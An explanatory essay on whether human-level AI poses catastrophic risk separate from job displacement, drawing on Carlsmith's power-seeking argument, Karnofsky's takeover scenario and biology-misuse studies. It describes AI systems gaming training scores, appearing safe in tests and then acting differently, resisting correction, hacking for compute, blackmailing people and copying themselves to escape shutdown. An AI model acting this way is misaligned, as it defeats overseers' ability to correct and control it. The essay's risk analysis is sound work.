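# Whether pursuing human-level AI carries catastrophic risk apart from its effect on jobs

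## What does it mean for the risk to be independent of job losses?

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as people who are skilled at it. Many writers use the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly the same thing, and several of the largest AI companies openly aim to build it. People who worry about it tend to have one of two fears. Some fear that it would take their jobs. Others hold that it could cause a catastrophe, killing people on a vast scale or ending human control over society, even if no employer ever laid anyone off. This second group is claiming that the risk is independent of job losses. The strength of that claim depends on what "independent" means, and people confuse the two fears because they are closely related.

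Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut made one such mix-up on 16 May 2023, while chairing a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI. The witnesses included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened by describing the displacement of millions of workers as "perhaps the biggest nightmare". During his questions, he read out an old statement in which Altman had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said to Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

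In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a post on her blog jesswhittles, Jess Whittlestone recalls that people all over Twitter mocked the remark, and she thinks they had reason to. (She puts the hearing in July. The same subcommittee did hold another hearing on AI that month.)

Altman didn't correct Blumenthal at first and talked about jobs instead. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs away entirely and that better ones would come. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that he had never told the senators what it was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", but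 he didn't explain how this might happen.

Altman had described a danger other than job losses eight years earlier. The line Blumenthal quoted comes from a 2015 blog post, written before OpenAI existed, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full on the forum LessWrong. Altman argued there that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone. He thought it more likely that the machine would be indifferent to people and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards bacteria. He added that programs often maximise the score they are given in ways their programmers didn't predict. In a companion post, he wrote that the first serious dangers would probably involve people and machines acting together,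 for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control.

In these stories, the catastrophe happens without anyone losing a job first. They are scenarios, not evidence, and the machine in the extinction story is superhuman, so the claim about human-level AI needs further support. But Blumenthal misunderstood what Altman meant.

### Two ways to define AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is about work, people who first learn of AGI from it can easily make the mistake of assuming that the danger is losing their jobs.

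Defining human-level AI by how well it does people's work doesn't imply that its risks depend on job losses. The definition concerns what a system can do, and a system might outperform accountants while it is still in a laboratory and every accountant is still employed. The definition also includes the words "highly autonomous", which are easy to overlook but bear on whether people could stop the system.

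OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Altman (2026) restated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. He put the prevention of catastrophic harm under one principle, and under another the suggestion that governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the wealth. *Our principles* therefore treats these as different problems, whatever Altman let pass at the hearing.

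In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives a definition that leaves the economy out altogether. He dislikes the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously in their ability at any kind of cognitive work, so there is no single human level to reach, and because machines' abilities are uneven. Current systems are far better than people at rapid arithmetic but, when he wrote, were worse at abstract reasoning. He also notes that "AGI" has become a loose term, citing reports of leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

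Aguirre's alternative is to ask about three properties:

- autonomy, or independence of action
- generality, or breadth of scope and the ability to adapt
- intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

A chess program is superhumanly competent but can do only one thing. A chat assistant is general but needs a person to keep directing it. For Aguirre, full AGI matches or exceeds top human experts in competence, generality and autonomy. He places "expert-competitive" AI one level below, where a system does most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy. Human-level AI, as defined at the start, falls somewhere around those two levels, but the definition doesn't specify autonomy, so a system could have the ability without acting independently. An AI system that does act independently is called an agent. It pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without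 approval of each one.

Aguirre's three properties explain the confusion better than the charter does. He observes that their combination makes humans so effective, and that it would also let people be "wholesale replaced by digital systems". Many employers want a competent, adaptable worker who needs no supervision, and people who fear a loss of control have in mind a system with those same traits. Although both fears can come from the same combination of properties, Aguirre counts the bulk automation of jobs and the loss of control as separate dangers, on a list that also includes concentrated power, weapons of mass destruction and war between states. The policy he proposes is to keep the three properties from being combined in one system.

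### Words for the two harms

Three labour terms have distinct meanings. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, whether or not anyone loses a job. Job displacement means that people lose jobs, or are not hired, because machines do the work. Technological unemployment is lasting, economy-wide joblessness caused by automation.

The witnesses in 2023 disagreed to different degrees about automation, displacement and technological unemployment. Altman described automation when he said people were using GPT-4 to get through parts of their work faster. He also predicted displacement without technological unemployment, with some jobs vanishing and better ones replacing them. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, expected roughly the same. Marcus warned that new jobs might not keep replacing old ones as they had in the past. He thought that AGI, perhaps fifty years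 off, would replace a large fraction of human jobs. One can accept everything Altman said about automation and still agree with Marcus about the long run.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves permanent harm. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes. In extinction, everyone is dead. In irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they can't restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it.

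Humans could be disempowered despite material prosperity, so a comfortable income for everyone would not by itself show that the catastrophe had been avoided.

Several routes could lead to such outcomes. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Misuse requires neither, since the system may do exactly what a malicious person asks. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each route needs its own evidence, and they don't treat any of them as an established forecast. By the same reasoning, proof that AI will cause severe economic disruption is not proof that it could kill everyone.

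### Three senses of "independent"

In the most natural sense, which is causal, the risk is independent of job losses if AI could lead to catastrophe by a path that doesn't involve them. One test is to imagine a perfectly enforced law that bans employers from ever replacing workers with machines, and ask whether the catastrophe could still happen. In Altman's 2015 scenario it could, because the machine's behavior doesn't depend on whether it replaces any workers.

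The claim requires only one path to catastrophe that doesn't depend on job losses. Other paths may still depend on them. Whittlestone describes one, taken from a paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit, Douglas and others, in which people who no longer contribute to the economy lose their power over it, until it stops maintaining what they need to survive. Someone can find both her scenario and Altman's convincing.

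Evidential independence is more demanding. It holds if learning about one risk tells us nothing about the other. In the notation of probability:

P(catastrophe | mass job loss) = P(catastrophe)

Mass job loss and catastrophe can be statistically dependent even when neither affects the other, if something else makes both more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date. If it arrives, mass job loss has a 60% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 5% and 1%. In both cases, neither event affects the other. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5.5%. If we learn only that mass job loss has happened, the chance that human-level AI has arrived rises to about 92%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 9.3%, even though the job loss does nothing to cause a catastrophe.

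Two problems are practically independent if solving one leaves the other in place. A guaranteed income could support every displaced worker without making an AI system obey an order to stop. Conversely, Aguirre notes that many of the dangers on his list would remain even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do reliably what people want. But practical independence depends on the remedy. Income support may address only job losses, while a limit on which systems companies may build could affect both job losses and catastrophic risk.

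A flood can ruin a farmer's crop and wash out the bridge to town. The two losses are causally independent, since the ruined crop didn't bring down the bridge. They are not evidentially independent, because a farmer who sees the flooded field has good reason to doubt that the bridge is still standing. Whether they are practically independent depends on the remedy. Reinforcing the bridge would not have saved the crop, but a dam upstream might have saved both. Similarly, "the risk has nothing to do with jobs" may be true in the causal sense, false in the evidential sense, and true or false in the practical sense depending on the policy under discussion.

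### Four possible worlds

Mass job loss either happens or it doesn't, and so does catastrophe, which gives four combinations.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **No mass job loss** | AI changes how people work, as earlier machines did, and most people who want a job have one. | People still have their jobs on the day an AI system escapes control or a group uses one to release a plague. |
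| **Mass job loss** | Machines do most of the paid work, and people, whether rich or poor as a result, stay alive and in charge. | Paid work disappears and a catastrophe happens too, whether or not one caused the other. |

Causal independence requires only that a catastrophe be possible without mass job loss. Evidential independence requires that a catastrophe be just as likely without mass job loss as with it. The invented numbers above don't meet this second condition, because the chance of catastrophe is 9.3% with mass job loss and about 3.7% without it. Whittlestone's scenario includes both mass job loss and a catastrophe, but so would a future in which AI replaced office workers and a terrorist group separately used it to make a weapon. We therefore couldn't tell from seeing both outcomes whether one had caused the other.

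### Two views about what matters most

The labour-first view is that the central concern about AI is job displacement and its consequences, which can include lost income, lost status, and less bargaining power for everyone who works for a living. People who hold this view can still believe catastrophe is possible. They may think it is remote or too speculative to plan around, or they may expect that job losses would be what caused it. Blumenthal expressed this view at the hearing, where he spoke of other harms too but ranked job displacement highest.

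On the catastrophe-first view, the central concern is loss of control or catastrophic misuse, whatever happens to jobs. Someone who holds this view may expect enormous job losses and want governments to address them, or may expect hardly any.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about priority, and it has affected how researchers divide up their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that people in AI safety tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, which treats economic harms, bias and privacy as marginal. They would prefer to define the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and to judge each effort on its merits. Under that definition, people who study layoffs and people who study loss of control are both doing AI safety, though they can still disagree about which problem is worse.

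## Why might human-level AI escape human control even if everyone kept a job?

Altman's 2015 story about an indifferent superhuman machine left out most of the steps between building it and losing control of it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out those steps as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each one a probability, so anyone who disagrees can identify the premise they reject.

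The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but models only the game, so it is not an APS system.

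### Six premises and a 5% estimate

Each probability in this table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
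| Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six premises is about employment. A ban on replacing workers with machines would weaken the premise about incentives, since saving on wages is one reason to build such systems. But companies and governments could still want them for research, military planning or new products, even if they kept all their staff.

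In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but changing one or two of them is enough to roughly double the total. Someone who is certain that companies will be able to build APS systems and will have strong reasons to do so can set both probabilities to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9%. Raising the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 80%, with his other original figures unchanged, gives about 10.3%.

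He acknowledges that these numbers are guesses. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worries that using a long chain of premises biases the total downward, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and struggle to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are already true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so he would add a percentage point or two.

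Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had made his own estimates without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had been too optimistic about the trillion-dollar premise and raised it to about 4%. This only weakly confirms Carlsmith's estimate, because Shah had commented on earlier stages of the report, and Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI are mostly people who worry about it.

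### Ability and incentives

Human-level AI could do the work of people who break into computer networks, plan military campaigns or talk strangers out of their savings. It would be hard to leave those abilities out, because auditors have to know how people hide money and security engineers have to know how people break into networks. Developers can train a system to refuse to use such skills, but it would still have them, so people's safety would depend on its objectives.

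An APS system differs slightly from human-level AI. It has to beat the best people, not just match skilled ones, but only at some tasks that bring power. In a footnote, Carlsmith says he would prefer a sharper threshold, the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He mentions workers there only as a measure of ability, as OpenAI's charter does.

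A 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and that comparing machines with people is futile. A machine can pass the bar exam largely by recalling the law, and lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

That warning about test scores is fair, but the argument for risk doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith agrees that cognitive ability has many dimensions, and he defines the systems he discusses by how well they do particular tasks. A program that can break into a bank's network can harm the bank whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems while being tested in 2026.

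Carlsmith argues that people would build systems that plan mainly because planning is useful, even though systems that only answer questions seem safer. Running a company, a laboratory or an election campaign means choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that can't do this can't do much of the work. The cheapest way to automate many tasks might also be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Planning could even appear in systems that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text.

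He isn't certain of this, because he thinks people have often been wrong to claim that machines will need the same abilities humans use for a task. A company might also split a chief executive's job among several narrow systems, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and another checking that the plans are legal. This would give human supervisors more places to step in. But together the systems would still pursue long-term earnings strategically, even if none of them did so alone, and the slower the supervisors were, the stronger the pressure to remove them would be.

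The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that such systems would spread quickly. They accept that AI may transform society, but expect it to do so as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the view that AI is something like a separate species. In slides of the same title, based on the same work, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, then companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in, and finally people start to use the product and adapt what they do to it. He points to a big gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model don't measure whether a product is useful.

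If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has years after a laboratory's breakthrough to notice problems before hospitals or power grids depend on it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Slow diffusion also doesn't delay the developer, which can run a system on its own computers the day after training ends, even though a hospital may take ten years to adopt it. Carlsmith expects the least cautious organisations to adopt first and put pressure on the rest, so the average speed of adoption may not be what matters.

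### How training can produce goals nobody intended

Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned AI systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, rather than with systems that make mistakes. An AI system that is trying to make money for its owner on the stock market but loses it through a bad forecast is incompetent but aligned, while one that skilfully steals from its owner is misaligned.

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behaviour, running it many times, and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the score. They don't write its objectives into it line by line. One problem is that the score may only stand in for what they want. When developers trained a system to win a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, which human judges scored on how well it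 grasped an object, learned to move its hand so that it looked to them as if it was grasping the object.

The grasping case is more worrying than the boat case because human approval is an obvious remedy for a badly chosen score, and here it rewarded the appearance of success. People can correct this when they can see what the system is doing, but that will be harder when the work is a thousand pages of code or a plan whose results won't be known for years.

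Training can also go wrong when the score measures exactly what developers want. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. The system may learn to look for the exit or for green arrows, and its score will be the same either way. The difference appears only in a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

Some researchers see human evolution as an example of this. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, safety and status, and who use birth control. Carlsmith also describes a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which evolving creatures could hide from predators in trees. Once past reproductive age, some were so attracted to trees that they starved rather than leave them.

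A system that has learned to pursue something other than what people want might still understand what they want, and behave accordingly for as long as that helped it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, states explicitly that for this to happen, some systems would have to be aware that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can tell training from use could pass every test and act differently afterwards.

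The boat, the grasping hand and the creatures in the trees show that training can produce unintended goals. But these are toy cases, and Carlsmith says problems like the boat are generally easy to fix in weak systems. It is an open empirical question how often training would produce unintended goals in a far more capable system if developers were looking for them.

### Why different goals could all lead to power-seeking

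Most unintended goals would be harmless to humanity as a whole. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. This is bad for town B, but the engineers can find and correct the fault.

Now suppose the same system plans strategically. If the engineers correct it, town A will get less electricity, so a plan that prevents the correction scores better on the faulty objective. So does a plan to hack into extra computers and use them to work out how best to supply town A. Nobody gave the system a goal of staying switched on or acquiring computers, but both are useful for supplying town A and would be just as useful for many other objectives.

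Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain goals help with almost any objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, listed several: continuing to exist, keeping the objective unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. OpenAI saw a simple version when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the others, and they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. But nobody had tried to discourage this, as a developer worried about power-seeking would.

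In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that people seek dominance because evolution selected for it, and that machines have no such history. Carlsmith replies that objections of this kind often miss the argument, which is that power helps with most objectives, including those a system acquired without evolution. This argument doesn't infer anything about machines from human ambition.

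Some point out that many intelligent people have no interest in power, which Carlsmith thinks has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people will never devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. People also live under laws, among others of roughly equal ability, and have moral objections to many ways of getting ahead. An AI system that was much more capable than the people around it and had no such objections could gain power more easily.

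The better objection is that training might remove power-seeking while leaving other faults in place. Developers will penalise any attempts they notice to seize resources or avoid shutdown, and a system might learn never to consider such plans. The grid system would still favour town A, but it would not resist when the engineers corrected it. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but he suspects it is difficult to achieve. The system would have to understand that power would help it and still leave power out of its plans every time. He says this part of the argument is one of the places where its concepts are most likely to mislead, because it assumes that advanced systems will plan coherently enough to be predicted this way.

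### Keeping dangerous systems out of use

A developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, which is much easier to build than one that would behave well in every possible situation. This is the main reason Carlsmith puts the alignment premise at 40% and not higher. Developers could, for example, build a system that is brilliant at cancer research but knows little about hacking or military strategy. They could also give systems short-term objectives, which leave little time to benefit from gaining power. Both measures would make systems less useful, since people will want help with long-term projects.

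Narayanan and Kapoor think human-level AI can be controlled in much the same way as other technologies. Engineers can restrict what a program has access to, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, and organisations can demand a record of reliable performance before trusting it with anything important. None of this requires developers to get the system's goals exactly right. Carlsmith accepts much of this argument. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and regulation, liability and self-interest to make companies cautious.

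Humans might lose control because AI systems can look safe when they aren't, and because companies are in a hurry. A record of reliability is good evidence about a machine that cannot recognise a test, but weaker evidence about one that can and would gain from passing. The Persuasion essay argues that people can now see what is going on, because users can click on the word "thinking" to read a chatbot's deliberations. That is useful as long as the text reflects what actually led to the answer and somebody reads it.

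Safe methods may also make a system slower, more expensive or less capable, which people in the field call an alignment tax. A company that uses these methods can lose customers to one that doesn't. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international agreement on this and compares the problem to climate change. Assuming that unsafe but attractive systems are easier to build than safe ones, he puts the chance of a trillion dollars' worth of harm at 65%.

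### Is human level enough?

A trillion dollars of damage would not come close to ending human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. To permanently disempower humanity, AI systems would have to defeat people who were trying to stop them. That may seem to require a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, disagrees in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He considers AI systems no more capable than people and asks how many there could be. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run a great many copies of it.

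His figures come, with adjustments, from a report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. They count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy working at human level uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The calculation is then:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 317 million years of work

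If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 317 million copies of the AI at once for a year. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would equal roughly 6% of that population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

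The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her full estimate, with the same amount of computation for training, would give about 32 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates for both training and running would give more than 317 million, because the training figure would rise by more than the running figure. The calculation also treats arithmetic as the only limit. There would be fewer copies if the system had to compute for a long time before each answer, or if memory or electricity ran short. Still, each copy would have to need over 1,000 times the computing power Karnofsky assumes before the copies numbered no more than Google's staff.

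So human-level AI may be enough to escape human control if many copies work together. Karnofsky assumes that they do, asking readers to imagine that people, for some odd reason, keep designing AI systems that cooperate to overthrow them. His calculation therefore supports only the premise that power-seeking could grow until it disempowers everyone. It does not show whether AI systems would seek power in the first place, although copies of one system would at least share any faults its training gave it.

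### Intelligence, power and the off switch

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not power, because what a person or machine can do to the world depends on money, tools, legal authority and other people's cooperation. Carlsmith partly concedes this. He notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice despite being much more intelligent, and that a single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

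Karnofsky argues that a large population of skilled AI workers could earn money by trading or selling research, and use it to pay people to rent property and servers for them. They could also persuade or blackmail people in important positions. He expects companies and armies to hand over a great deal of power voluntarily, because putting AI in charge of vehicles, factories and drones would be profitable or useful.

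The obvious countermeasure is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks they could avoid open conflict until they had computers that people couldn't easily reach. They might rent these through human allies, or exploit security holes so that a company's servers seemed to be doing normal work. Running fewer copies wouldn't fully protect people, because a single system that escaped onto rented computers could copy itself. Karnofsky calls this part of his essay speculative. Each step could fail or expose the whole plan, and he gives no probability for any of them.

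Keeping everyone in work could make a takeover harder. If people still ran the power stations, ports and chip factories, hostile AI systems would need their cooperation, or robots to replace them, to keep their own computers running. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might find automated infrastructure easier to exploit than infrastructure that relies on people. Full employment would therefore put more people in a position to refuse. This protection would be limited, since people who thought they were working for an ordinary company would have no reason to refuse.

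### AI that does AI research

AI research is cognitive work, so human-level AI could do it. If even a small proportion of the 317 million copies did AI research, they would far outnumber the people in the field today. Better AI systems would then do better research and produce still better systems. Karnofsky describes one such feedback loop, in which the copies find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

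Whether such a loop would sustain itself depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another r times as large. If r is 0.5, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first, and progress levels off. If r is 0.9, the total is ten times the first improvement. If r is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

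AI systems can write a lot of code without making r large. If half of a research project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, an AI system that wrote all the code instantly would only double the project's speed. A laboratory could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still be far from a self-sustaining loop. Better evidence of such a loop would be a shorter time between AI generations, with the number of chips and human researchers held constant.

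The Persuasion essay makes two arguments against a runaway loop. The first is that computers have helped to write programs since the first high-level languages, such as Fortran, which turned a programmer's short commands into many machine instructions, and that an AI system that writes code from plain English is the latest stage of that development. The second is that virtually all real processes reach an equilibrium and then stop improving.

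Both points are true but limited. Fortran left the programmer to decide what to write and whether the result was good, while an automated researcher would make those decisions too. A process can also level off at a very high point. Chess programs may have a maximum strength, but they passed the best human players long before reaching it.

Sienicki and Sienicki cautioned in October 2026 that many catastrophe scenarios still depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated. A self-sustaining loop of AI self-improvement would be one of them. Carlsmith deliberately puts little weight on rapid self-improvement, which makes the danger harder to dismiss. In his account, a fast loop mainly makes things worse by leaving people less time to find and correct faults.

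### Would people correct the problem in time?

LeCun is optimistic because he expects progress toward human-level AI to be gradual. He thinks engineers will build weaker systems first, find out how they fail and add safeguards at each stage, as they did to make jet engines reliable. If someone builds a dangerous system anyway, he expects that other people's AI systems can help stop it.

Carlsmith expects warning signs, and he thinks a frightening failure could lead to laws and international agreements that seem impossible today. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He estimates a 60% chance that people would contain even a trillion-dollar failure before it became permanent.

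A misaligned AI system with long-term objectives might behave well in tests so that people would deploy it, and might continue to behave well for years after they had started to rely on it. LeCun's comparison with jet engines fails in this important respect, because an engine can't hide a fault in order to pass a test. Engineers would learn a lot from the AI systems that failed early and very little from the ones that waited. Karnofsky makes a similar point about civil wars, which often have warning signs but can still break out quickly once a rebellion looks likely to succeed. AI systems used for defence would help only if they weren't misaligned in the same way.

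Carlsmith assigns 95% to the final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. Carlsmith doubts some people's view that any sufficiently intelligent being will discover what is right and act on it. A program built to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, and won't start trying to win.

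### The weakest premises

The two premises to which Carlsmith gives 40% are the most open to doubt. One is that power-seeking systems are much easier to build than equally useful systems that don't seek power. There is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, and a plausible argument that power would help a system achieve most of them. There is much less evidence that a capable system would still seek power after its developers had tried hard to train it not to. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction when they write that the argument doesn't imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

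The other claim is that the harm would grow from very expensive to permanent. Karnofsky's calculation makes this more plausible by showing that AI systems wouldn't have to be superhuman. It doesn't show that they could obtain secure computers, money and weapons while billions of people had strong reasons to stop them.

If both of these numbers were 20% and the other four stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 5% to about 1.3%. If both were 80%, it would rise to about 21%.

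## Could people use such systems to cause a catastrophe or seize power?

If a person deliberately gives an AI system a harmful goal, the system only has to be capable and follow instructions to be dangerous. This danger doesn't depend on the claim that training produces systems that seek power, which is one of the weak points in Carlsmith's argument.

Most plans to harm a very large number of people need helpers. A group that wants a biological weapon needs someone who can make it, and a general who wants to be a dictator needs soldiers. Many of the people they ask will refuse, and some will call the police. An AI system that could do the work instead would remove that obstacle without anyone losing a job.

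OpenAI plans for misuse separately from misbehaviour by its models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, lists malicious users as one route to severe harm and unauthorised actions by the model, with no malicious user involved, as another.

### Help for laboratory novices

Because pathogens can spread, a small group that managed to make and release one could cause harm far out of proportion to its size. Chatbots can supply a great deal of information about virology, but much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

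In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

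Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI on its main outcome, but it would probably have missed a fairly large one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people completed the tasks, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

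The chatbots may have helped a little on other measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than doubling the success rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

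This is good evidence that AI didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about later models. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models often gave them wrong technical answers, which a beginner may not recognise. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

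The trial also left out some of the hardest parts. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real group would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. A modest benefit in the trial could therefore be even smaller outside it. But the trial did not measure how much AI helps people who are already good at biology.

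### What developers say about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two thresholds for a model's ability to help people make biological and chemical weapons. The lower one, which OpenAI calls High and Anthropic calls CB-1, roughly covers helping people with little expertise make known weapons. The higher one, called Critical or CB-2, covers new weapons that would normally require rare expertise. In September 2026 both companies treated their newest models as having reached the lower threshold but judged that they had not reached the higher one.

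According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the High rating is a precaution. Astra scored 56% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, on which a score of 31% would put a human expert in about the top fifth. The laboratory trial is a reason to interpret this score cautiously, since the chatbots there had also done well on written biology tests. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level.

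A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Using a model this way would not change employment figures, because hardly any of those specialists would have agreed to do the work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes an exercise that tested this indirectly. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

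Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. It judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons made with the model's help to be low, though higher than for any earlier model.

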